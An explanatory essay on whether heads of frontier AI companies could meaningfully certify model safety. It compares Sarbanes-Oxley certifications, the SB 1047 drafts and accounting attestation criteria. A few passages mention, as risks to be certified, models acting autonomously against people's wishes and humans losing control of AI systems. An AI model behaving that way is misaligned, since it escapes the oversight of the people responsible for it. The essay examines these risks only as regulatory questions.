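# Whether AI safety standards are settled enough for executives to certify

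## What an executive certification says and what makes it checkable

An executive certification is a statement that a senior company officer signs personally, and the law can punish the signer if it is false. It is one kind of attestation, which is a formal statement by an executive, a company or an outside auditor that something is true. The best-known executive certifications in the United States are those that the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to sign on their companies' accounts. They are the obvious precedent for making the heads of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, personally answerable for safety.

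Whether the precedent carries over depends on what supports the signature. A certification has a signer, a claim, criteria by which other people can judge the claim true or false, evidence that someone other than the signer can inspect, and a penalty for signing falsely. Without criteria, a court has nothing to compare the claim with, and without evidence, a false claim can stand because nobody can show that it is false.

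### Section 302: the officers' certificate

The text of section 302 is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The signers are the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer, and they sign with every annual and quarterly report. Their certificate contains six statements:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading.
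3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's financial condition and results.
4. The signing officers are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches the officers, have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and have presented their conclusions in it.
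5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. They have also identified any material weaknesses to the auditors.
6. They have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

An internal control is a company procedure, such as requiring two people to approve every large payment, that is meant to prevent or detect errors and breaches and that others can test. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls serious enough that a major error could go undetected. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added a formal definition of the term to its rules in 2007.

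Only two of the six statements, the ones about untrue facts and fair presentation, are directly about whether the report is right. The rest are mostly about what the officers did, such as reading the report, building and evaluating controls, and telling the auditors about problems. A statement that someone took stated steps is a process attestation, and an officer can usually know whether it is true without consulting an accountant.

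Congress left the details of section 302 to the SEC. The resulting rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), sets the exact wording of the certificate. Officers may not make even a trivial change to it or have someone else sign under a power of attorney. But the rule prescribes no particular procedure for evaluating controls and lets each company develop one that suits its business. Under the rule, the statement on controls covers the procedures by which a company gathers any material information it must disclose, financial or not. The SEC revised the paragraphs on controls in 2003 but kept this design.

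The phrase "based on such officer's knowledge" is one of three that limit what the officer promises. It allows for an officer who signs in good faith without having seen every invoice and turns out to be wrong. The statement on controls narrows this protection. The same officer has affirmed that she designed a system to bring material information to her, so she can't easily claim that nobody told her.

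The phrase "in all material respects" allows for small errors. An error is material, roughly, if it would matter to a reasonable investor. For the certificate, the SEC used the materiality tests that already governed company disclosure.

The phrase "fairly presents" leaves room for judgement, since more than one honest picture of a company may be possible. But the SEC took Congress to have meant a broader standard than generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules. On its reading, fair presentation includes choosing suitable accounting policies, applying them properly, and adding any further disclosure investors need for a materially complete picture. The commission cited a 1969 appeals court decision, *United States v. Simon*, for the point that accounts can conform to GAAP and still fall short of the antifraud laws. So even in finance, which has detailed rules,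 officers certify more than compliance with those rules.

### Section 404: management's report and the auditor's opinion

Section 404, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, provides much of the means for testing the officers' statements about controls. In each annual report, management must accept responsibility for internal control over financial reporting and assess whether that control was effective at the end of the financial year. The firm that audits the accounts must then "attest to, and report on" management's assessment.

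Calling controls "effective" means little without a benchmark, and people raised this complaint while the SEC was writing the rule. The commission had proposed to define internal control by reference to an auditing standard meant for accountants planning an audit. According to the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), several commenters replied that this standard gave managers no measure for judging whether their controls were effective. The American Bar Association's committees thought companies could not implement the rule effectively without such criteria. The final rule requires management to name the framework it used to evaluate its controls.

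For that framework, the SEC endorsed an existing one, the *Internal Control–Integrated Framework*, which COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance bodies, had published in 1992. It also named a Canadian and a British framework as suitable. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, a framework must be free of bias, allow consistent measurement, include all the factors relevant to judging whether the controls work, and be relevant to financial reporting. COSO divided internal control into the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. It promised "reasonable assurance", which is another concession, since good controls can fail.

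Some commenters wanted the SEC's definition to cover a company's management of risk in general. The commission refused, partly because independent accountants had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting. Its decision limited the claim to what those accountants knew how to check.

Congress defined an audit as an examination of a company's financial statements by an independent accounting firm, under set rules, "for the purpose of expressing an opinion on such statements". An audit report must contain either that opinion or a declaration that the firm can express none. An auditor who cannot reach a view therefore has a recognised way to say so, without either approving the statements or accusing the company. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects them and disciplines them.

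Congress exempted smaller and newer companies from the auditor's attestation on controls, though not from management's own assessment. Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status* puts the current general threshold at a public float (the market value of the shares in outsiders' hands) of $75 million. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the attestation only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion and at least 60 months of reporting behind them. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports the commission's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would fall outside that group, though they account for only about 6.5% of total float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form and questioned whether Congress had given the commission authority to make so large a change. *Less Is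 More* (2026), from the law firm Seyfarth, described the proposal as not yet final in early November 2026. Under the proposal, an AI developer that listed its shares would generally be exempt from the auditor's attestation for its first five years on the market, whatever its size.

### Section 906: the criminal certificate

Section 906, which Congress placed in the federal criminal code (Title 18), requires a separate statement with every periodic report that contains financial statements. In it, the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that its information fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results.

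An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. For an officer who "willfully" certifies with the same knowledge, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. Congress did not define "willfully" in the section, but the word presumably requires more than knowledge, since both offenses already require that.

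In this certificate, the officer states that the report complies, without the qualifier "based on my knowledge." Knowledge matters only for criminal punishment, so an officer who signs an inaccurate report in good faith has certified something false but has not committed a crime under section 906.

Executives face civil as well as criminal liability. A false section 302 certificate can lead to an action by the SEC and, under the antifraud rules, lawsuits by private investors. Under section 304, if a company has to correct its accounts because misconduct led it to materially break the reporting rules, the chief executive and chief financial officer must hand back bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the original accounts came out. Section 304 does not expressly require the misconduct to be their own.

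### Revenue a quarter early

Suppose a company that makes industrial machines reports revenue of $1 billion for the year ending 31 December, up from $960 million the year before. The $1 billion includes $60 million for machines that reached the customer on the following 9 January. If the chief executive signs a certificate for that report, is the certificate false?

An accountant can work out the correct revenue figure largely from the accounting rule, without judging whether the business is in good health. Under GAAP, a company books revenue from a sale of goods when control of them passes to the customer. If control passed on delivery under this contract, the $60 million belongs to the first quarter of the new year, and the correct figure for the old year is $940 million.

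Applying the rule requires a date, which can be established from the contract with its delivery terms, a carrier's receipt from 9 January, and a ledger entry from December. The SEC's definition of internal control includes keeping records that reflect transactions accurately "in reasonable detail", so a company that could not produce the receipt would have a different problem, a weakness in its internal control that its officers should have found when they evaluated the controls.

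Then the auditor, who does not work for the chief executive, can compare the receipt with the ledger. If the company's controls over sales are well designed and working, the auditor may rely on them and test fewer sales. If the controls are poor, the auditor has to test more sales directly, for instance by pulling those from the last days of December and checking when each delivery arrived. Because audits rely on sampling, the auditor may still miss this sale, but anyone who reopens the file later can repeat the comparison.

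So the accounts were wrong. Deciding whether they were wrong in a material respect takes some judgement, but it is not hard here because the early booking turned a 2% fall in revenue into 4% growth. If the amount booked early had been $60,000, the certificate would very probably still have been true.

The remaining question is what she knew. If the sales director told her on 30 December that the machines were still in the warehouse, her statement under section 302 was false and she could be prosecuted under section 906. If a regional manager forged the delivery papers and deceived everyone above him, she may have signed honestly. Her statement about controls would then need checking, including whether she evaluated them and reported the weaknesses she found. She could lose her bonus even if she avoids prison.

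This is an easy case. Accounts also contain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and two competent accountants can record different amounts from the same evidence. The rules narrow the range of defensible estimates but do not determine a single answer. Even company accounts can be checked only to a degree, and it would be unfair to hold AI to a standard of certainty that they do not meet.

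### The same signature on an AI model

People have already proposed executive certification for subjects other than financial accounts. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese argued in The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* that the chief executives of aircraft manufacturers should certify safety as they already certify accounts. To the objection that a chief executive lacks the time and expertise to review hundreds of technical tests, they answered that no chief executive can know every bookkeeping entry either. That is a good answer about the signer, but it assumes that the tests exist and that engineers broadly know what passing them means. Boeing's engineers and managers were already taking part in a safety certification under federal aviation rules, and the proposal was to add the chief executive's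 signature.

If the machine maker's certificate said "this model is safe" instead of giving a revenue figure, and the chief executive of an AI company signed it, based on her knowledge and in all material respects, she would be making a substantive safety claim. Such a claim is about the model or its risk, rather than about whether her company ran certain tests. If somebody used the model to do serious damage a year later, a prosecutor examining the certificate would need criteria equivalent to the rule about delivery, evidence equivalent to the receipt, and someone able to check that evidence against the claim. Which of the five parts (signer, claim, criteria, evidence, penalty) is missing?

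People who take the question seriously could hold any of four views. The first is that the law should make AI executives certify now, because a personal penalty will push companies to build the controls and tests needed to support a signature. The second is that the law should wait for agreed criteria, because without them neither the signer nor a court can tell a true certificate from a false one. The third is that executives should certify only facts and process, such as which tests the company ran, what they found and whether it followed its own published rules, and not safety itself. The fourth is that a qualified person should certify a professional judgement that the model is safe enough for a stated use, much as an engineer signs off on a bridge. The law would punish them for reaching that judgement dishonestly or carelessly, but not simply for being wrong.

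## The case for making AI executives certify now

Much of what outsiders know about how dangerous a frontier AI model is comes from the company that built it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem can fly, and public companies don't choose whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, but AI companies "grade their own homework". Some of the industry's own staff agree. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of a state AI bill, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies write that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that governance structures they design themselves would not change this.

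Advocates of certification think that requiring a personal signature would change how AI companies work internally. At present, a chief executive can be unaware of a worrying test result and face no penalty for it. A yearly certificate modelled on section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would make it hard for her to claim she didn't know. If an engineer thought the biology tests were too lenient, she would need to hear about it, and would probably want a written answer on file before she signed.

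Supporters of certifying now expect the requirement to lead to standards. An executive who has to sign that her company's testing was adequate will want a definition of "adequate" that she could show to a jury, and so will her lawyers and the company's insurers. Companies would run more legal risk by each defending a private definition than by sharing one, so they would have a reason to agree on a standard, which they now lack. On this view, waiting for standards first is a mistake, because many of the people best able to write them work for companies that lose little while none exist.

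A signed claim also gives an auditor something to audit. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, has looked at financial assurance as a model for AI. It describes financial audits as "reviews of management's certified claims" about controls and reported figures. If management claims nothing, the auditor has to make the claim as well as check it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in 2026, would strengthen outside auditing of AI developers. According to Accounting Today, the largest developers would have to publish risk-management frameworks, report critical safety incidents within days, and submit to audits by independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license. Accounting Today criticizes the bill for responding to problems only after someone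 discovers them. A yearly certificate would partly address that criticism, because an officer who must sign on a fixed date has to look for problems even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Carrying Sarbanes-Oxley over

Existing securities law offers a quick way to make AI executives certify. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) urges lawmakers to reverse changes in the JOBS Act of 2012 that let large private firms avoid public registration and reporting. If an AI company had to file periodic reports, its officers would have to sign section 302 certificates, which cover more than financial information. But the paper recommends that disclosure focus on material impacts, "not abstract capabilities". A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen could count as an abstract capability until someone uses it, so executives might not have to certify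 the most important claim.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint posted without peer review, goes further and proposes a new regime modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It finds that the AI industry has the same conditions that produced the accounting failures behind that Act: companies know far more than outsiders do, their incentives reward the wrong behaviour, they report on themselves, and nobody has to verify the reports. Executives face no personal liability for misrepresenting what a model can do, how it performed in safety tests or whether it is ready for release.

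The preprint borrows four parts of the 2002 Act: personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. It adapts them to questions that accountants do not face, including how to verify what a model can do and whether a given deployment is appropriate. It also adds two provisions with no counterpart in finance. Companies would have to disclose features that make a system seem human, and nobody could escape responsibility by treating the AI as a legal person responsible for its own actions. The second provision fits the purpose of personal certification, which is to ensure that an identifiable human is always responsible.

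The parallel explains why a company might misreport, but not how well AI safety can be measured. The harms cited in the preprint also differ from the catastrophes that frontier AI laws usually address. They include suicides linked to chatbot conversations, hospital admissions for AI-associated psychosis, and chatbots' failure to recognise users in crisis. Safety against some of these harms looks easier to certify, because researchers have already tested how chatbots respond to people in crisis, and whether a company gave its chatbot a human-sounding persona is a plain fact. It is much harder to establish whether a model could help a terrorist.

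### The aviation proposal

The closest argument from a technical field is Blazer and Coglianese's 2019 proposal for aircraft manufacturers. Their main concern was that the people who signed certifications did not set the budget. They noted in The Regulatory Review that the engineers and managers who certified the 737 MAX could already face criminal charges for false reports to the government. But prosecuting them would not change top executives' incentives.

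Boeing wrote in a 2015 filing that new programmes such as the MAX carried increased risks in meeting their "development, testing, production and certification schedules". It also wrote that managers would keep looking for ways to cut costs. So people at the company knew that schedule, cost and safety might conflict, and no senior executive had to sign a statement that they hadn't. The victims' families could sue, but damages are paid after the crash, and not by the chief executive.

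Blazer and Coglianese also pointed out that Boeing's chief executive had two aeronautical degrees, and so presumably knew more about aircraft safety than about the accounts he was already signing. Even a chief executive without that training chooses the people who do the safety work and oversees the controls on it. They based their claim that certification works on surveys in which auditors and company directors credited Sarbanes-Oxley with more careful reporting.

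The argument about incentives applies to AI almost unchanged, since AI developers also race to beat rivals and watch costs. But AI has no equivalent of the federal safety certification system that the executive's signature relies on.

### SB 1047: two certificates

California came closest to writing the idea into law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to others of similar ability.

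It dealt with "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if someone could use it to cause any of the following harms, and the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without it: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human, or threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if outside experts had to modify the model to bring it out.

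As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) contained two different certificates. The bolder was the "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or may come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. The developer had to consider whether it could make this determination before it began training. If it did make one, it had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury, the crime of knowingly swearing to something false. The clause did not specify who at the company would sign.

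The bill let a developer make the determination before a model existed if the planned model would do worse, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a determination. A developer at the front of the field would rarely have such a model to compare with.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it had to apply safeguards and file the second certificate each year. This certificate stated that the company had complied with the bill and was signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The clause did not yet mention perjury.

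Wiener soon adjusted both. By 20 March, according to the Senate committee's analysis, the bill excused a good-faith error in the safety determination if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The 16 April text, now titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. It also required the officer to sign the yearly certificate under penalty of perjury.

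Much of what the officer would have sworn to concerned process: that the company had a written safety and security protocol, reviewed it every year, and could shut the model down. Other requirements called for a judgment about safety. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The company also had to hold back any model that still carried an "unreasonable risk". An officer who swore to compliance would therefore have been making a substantive claim about safety, even though the attestation appeared to be about process.

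The drafters tried to supply criteria. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it, and it had to name the test results that would suffice. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a weakness in testing that a comparable developer, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already identified. Wiener's bill also set up a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance and standards and accredit outside certifiers while the first certificates were falling due, rather than relying on frightened signers to bring standards into being.

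The certificate also allowed the officer to express doubt. The officer had to assess the risk that the company could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent harm, and an honest signer could have written that this risk was considerable.

### The June rewrite

By June the test for the exemption had changed from whether the developer could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability to whether it could provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. The bill defined this phrase mostly in negative terms, specifying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Accountants use the same phrase, as in COSO's internal control framework, but they have decades of practice to give it meaning.

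A developer had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could only find out by testing it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber overstated the consequence, since a developer without an exemption could still train the model under safeguards. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing, and it saw little sense in exempting some of the most powerful models altogether. Its amendments removed the exemption.

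After that, no developer could escape the bill's duties by swearing that its model was harmless. The yearly certificate, sworn under penalty of perjury, remained and now applied to every developer of a covered model, which by then meant one that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Another sworn certificate was due within 30 days of a model's first release. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

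The committee also required the signing officer to describe how she had verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the testing that supported the certificate and the third parties she relied on. This may be the best idea in the bill. Section 302 requires officers to state their conclusions about controls, but not to list what they read. An executive can sign a bare statement of compliance in a minute, but having to list her evidence may show her, before she signs, that she has too little.

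### Could honest engineers go to jail?

Perjury became the most heated part of the argument. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collects several attacks. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Another critic said the proposed Frontier Model Division could jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research.

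Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model or harms that result from it. He was right. As Brookings explains, a California prosecutor has to show that the defendant willfully stated that something was true while knowing it was false. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certificate, so engineers below that rank did not.

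But his reply also weakens the case for certification. If perjury covers only people who know that what they sign is false, a loosely worded claim protects dishonest signers as well as honest ones. If an officer swore that the protocol provides reasonable assurance when half her testers thought it didn't, a prosecutor would have to prove that she didn't believe it, and she could point to the testers who thought it did. (Whether a court would enforce a criminal law worded that loosely is a separate question.) According to Brookings, prosecutors seldom charge perjury and convict even less often because intent is hard to prove, so the threat serves mainly to impress on people that they must tell the truth. That may be useful, but it is much weaker than a serious prospect of prison for a chief executive who misleads the public.

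Brookings also records a better version of the objection, which was that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. An acquittal two years later would not undo the harm to the person who had signed.

### August: the penalty goes and the signature stays

In August Wiener dropped the criminal penalty. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Certificates became "statements of compliance" addressed to the state attorney general. A false statement would fall under existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies, and the bill created no new crime. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its job of issuing guidance to an existing state agency.

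"Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", which Calvin defined as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. He said the reason was that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. The change shifted the test from how the model will turn out to how the developer behaved, and courts have been judging reasonable care for centuries. Brookings expected less rigour about safety and more certainty about the law as a result. It doubted that removing the perjury penalty would matter much, because convictions were so rare. It thought a more important amendment was one requested by the AI developer Anthropic, which allowed the attorney general to sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent.

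The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance, with a description of how that officer had checked compliance. It moved the outside audit up to 2026, made it annual, and had the auditor assess the developer's internal controls. It also continued to prohibit the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so signing the statement implied a judgment about the model itself.

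A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. This clause comes close to writing into law the theory that standards develop in response to liability. Each company would have had a legal reason to watch its rivals' protocols and keep up with them. But it might also have encouraged them all to settle on a level of safety they found comfortable.

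The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no officer signed the statement and no court interpreted it.

### Signatures first, standards after

TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that some critics of SB 1047 thought it too early to standardise AI evaluations while NIST and other agencies were still working on the standards. Advocates of certifying now reply that this work will go faster once executives have to certify. An argument about incentives can make that plausible, but showing that it is true requires evidence of what happens when a legal duty takes effect before there is a way to check compliance.

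The examples so far don't show whether executive certification can work before standards are settled. Aviation had its tests before anyone proposed the extra signature, and California's bill never took effect. In finance, the COSO framework was already ten years old when Congress required executives to certify financial reports.

Supporters of this view need an example of a field in which executives became liable for a claim that nobody yet knew how to check, and in which having to sign led to a usable way of checking it. The resulting standard would also have to measure the danger itself. An executive who fears prosecution wants a standard she can prove she met, and it is far easier to prove that every employee attended the safety training than that a model cannot help someone build a weapon.

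## The case for waiting until there are agreed criteria

Professional standards allow an outside accountant to check a company's safety certificate only if there are "suitable criteria", meaning benchmarks clear enough that competent people applying them to the same facts would usually reach similar answers. Those who want to wait argue that, until such criteria exist, the law should not make executives sign a statement that an accountant would have to refuse to check.

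People who favor waiting think a certificate signed before there are agreed criteria would be meaningless if a careless executive could sign it without risk. They also think it would be unfair to an honest executive if she learned what she had promised only when a jury decided it. Which of these happens may depend mostly on whether there has been a disaster.

### The accountants' rule

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) keeps one version of the American rule in *AT Section 101*, which requires an accountant to have reason to believe that the subject is "capable of evaluation against criteria that are suitable and available to users". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote that text and in 2017 replaced its own copy with new standards, which open with a section called AT-C 105. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA based that section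 on *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Secureframe, a compliance software company, still lists the AICPA's tests for suitable criteria as the four in the older text, which match the tests for a control framework under section 404. The international standard has five, with slightly different names.

| Test | PCAOB text | IAASB text |
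|---|---|---|
| Objectivity (IAASB: neutrality) | Criteria are free from bias | The resulting information is free from bias, as appropriate in the circumstances |
| Measurability (IAASB: reliability) | Criteria permit reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words | Different practitioners can measure or evaluate the subject reasonably consistently in similar circumstances |
| Completeness | Criteria omit no relevant factor that would alter the conclusion | The information omits no relevant factor that could reasonably affect users' decisions |
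| Relevance | Criteria are relevant to the subject | The information helps its intended users make decisions |
| Understandability | Not a separate test | The intended users can understand the information |

Both bodies also require that users can see the criteria or already understand them, and both rule out vague criteria. The PCAOB tells accountants not to take a job if the criteria are too subjective or vague to give reasonably consistent measurements. It also defines an assertion as a declaration about whether something conforms to chosen criteria. By that definition, an executive who signs "this model is safe" without naming criteria hasn't made an assertion.

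These rules bind accountants and don't stop a legislature from requiring executives to sign any certification it chooses. The argument for waiting therefore relies on an analogy, but the analogy is close, because advocates of certification usually want an outside auditor to check the certificate, and the auditor would have to follow these rules.

### One sentence, test by test

Under SB 1047, officers would have had to stand behind something close to the sentence "this model does not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". That sentence is more relevant than almost anything else a company could sign, because it answers the question the public and the government are asking. But changing it to meet the other tests tends to make it less relevant. For example, a model's score on a set of biology questions is easy to measure, but a reader who learns the score still doesn't know whether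 to worry.

The sentence is weakest on measurability. Suppose two experienced evaluators study the same test results. One puts the chance that the model helps someone cause mass deaths within a year at one in a thousand, and the other puts it at one in a million. Neither may be able to show that the other is wrong. Even if they settled on one in a hundred thousand, they might disagree about whether that risk is unreasonable, which depends on how much good the model does and who bears the risk. More testing could narrow their disagreement about the probability, but not about whether the risk is unreasonable.

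Accountants have faced a milder version of this problem. *AT Section 501*, an older PCAOB standard on internal control, told them not to accept managers' claims that controls were "very effective", because competent people using the same criteria would not ordinarily reach similar conclusions. They could accept "effective", which managers could measure against a framework such as COSO's. A defender of the safety sentence can fairly say that "unreasonable" is no vaguer than "effective" once was, and that it needs a comparable framework. That is a good answer, but it also supports building the framework before executives certify.

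Or the defender could put a threshold in place of the adjective. An executive might certify that, in a stated trial, novices using the model did no more than 10 percentage points better at a laboratory task than novices using a search engine. Two evaluators could probably agree on whether that was true. But somebody had to pick the 10, and whoever picked it made the judgement about reasonable risk that the executive now doesn't have to make. (How much such trials can establish is a separate matter.)

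CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported that accountants were already attesting to new subjects that nobody could fully measure in numbers, and that the AICPA had issued guidance on judging materiality for these subjects. The PCAOB's *AT Section 301* covers work on forward-looking financial statements, and the PCAOB accepts that reasonable estimates will vary more for forecasts than for past results. So being about the future doesn't disqualify a claim from attestation. But a sales forecast can be checked against actual sales within a year or so, while a forecast that a model will cause no catastrophe will nearly always look right, even when the risk was much too high.

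Completeness is a problem because nobody has a full list of what would change the answer. That list would include who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, whether a thief could copy it, and what a skilled user could add to it after release. The obvious fix is to limit the certified statement to named harms, as California's drafters did. The IAASB lets an accountant report on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though she may need to make clear that she hasn't covered the rest. A company could then certify something about biological weapons and stay silent about whether its model might act on its own against people's wishes. To guard against selective reporting, the IAASB suggests that an accountant reporting on a company's successful environmental programmes consider whether the company has left out bigger ones that did worse.

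Objectivity depends on who writes the criteria. A developer that judges "unreasonable" by its own frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, could set the threshold so that its next model narrowly passes. The PCAOB allows criteria written by the client, but the accountant has to apply the four tests to them herself. If a group of experts wrote the criteria and invited public comment, she can ordinarily treat them as suitable. A lack of objectivity is the easiest failure to fix, because it takes a committee and a fair procedure rather than a scientific discovery.

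Computer security already has agreed criteria, issued by the AICPA. *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) went through public comment, and under AT-C 105, criteria from a body the AICPA has designated are suitable by definition. But an accountant who uses them reports on whether a company's controls are good enough to meet the company's own objectives, which come partly from its promises to customers. The availability category, for example, sets no minimum level of performance. The accountant can also give a favorable report on security controls without promising that nobody will break in. The criteria are therefore a useful precedent for having executives certify their controls over AI risk, but a weak one for having them certify a statement about catastrophe.

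Although the sentence is in plain English, an anxious reader may take it to mean "this model is safe" when a lawyer would see room in it for a good deal of risk. Defining the terms in the certificate would mostly fix that. Adding a version number and a date would make clear whether the executive is vouching only for the model she tested or also for later updates.

Making the criteria available is harder. The PCAOB's example of a criterion that needs no publishing is distance in feet. Unreasonable risk has no such commonly understood meaning, so readers would need to see the benchmark itself. A detailed benchmark for biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish responsibly. An accountant can use criteria that only some people can see, but must then restrict the report to those people. The public certificate might therefore become a confidential one for a government office.

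### Promising less, or signing anyway

If competent people couldn't get similar results using the criteria, the PCAOB doesn't allow an accountant to do even a review, which is a lighter check than an examination. This rules out one way of asking her for something weaker than a full opinion.

Two other kinds of engagement are more promising. In the first, covered by the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, an accountant agrees on criteria in advance with the named readers of her report, carries out specific procedures, and reports her findings only to those readers. In the second, new in 2020, she measures the subject herself, and the company doesn't have to sign an assertion. CPA Practice Advisor suggested this would suit emerging subjects that companies lack the expertise to measure. But in frontier AI, the companies have much of the expertise, and outsiders are short of it. The second kind would also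 remove the executive's statement about the model, which is what advocates of certification want most.

Under the IAASB's standard, an accountant may take on an audit that fails the tests if the law requires it, but she may not claim in her report that she followed the standard. That omission would give readers at least a hint that something was missing. An executive who is legally required to sign a bare certificate of safety has no similar option, because her company breaks the law if she refuses.

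### Wanting standards first and wanting no mandate

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI. The company asked Congress to require evaluations of severe risks, public transparency reports and yearly outside audits. It also asked Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release, and to override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology and found that it relied on measurements and definitions that do not exist.

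Khan finds no agreed way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development or how likely people are to lose control of a system, and she thinks even cyber and weapons-related abilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. There is also no real pool of qualified auditors. The blueprint's duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the phrase "severe risk", which OpenAI never defined. Khan doesn't discuss executives' signatures, but an officer who certified compliance with a law based on the blueprint would be certifying compliance with duties that depend on an undefined term.

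Khan worries that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the evaluation methods would take years to develop, so for a time companies might face neither a working state law nor a working federal one. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is already in force with its own definitions and penalties. She thinks Congress can still act in the meantime, and regards published safety frameworks and transparency reports as the part most ready to enact because companies already produce them. She also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them directly instead of waiting for a private auditing industry to grow.

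David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, seems to start from a similar doubt. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Bloomberg, 30 September 2026) that Sacks has dismissed outside assessments of AI as "pseudoscience". Eastland does not give his reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether he thinks the science is young or bogus. If it is young, the remedy is to fund more research, but if it is bogus, no standard will ever be good enough and the wait will never end. His objection would also apply to companies' own public assurances about their models, which rely on many of the same methods.

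The Trump administration has held that AI companies should police themselves. The accord Eastland describes, which Trump and industry leaders signed on 29 September, follows that approach and has no legal force. It does recommend outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee on safety, and says "it may make sense to codify" these later.

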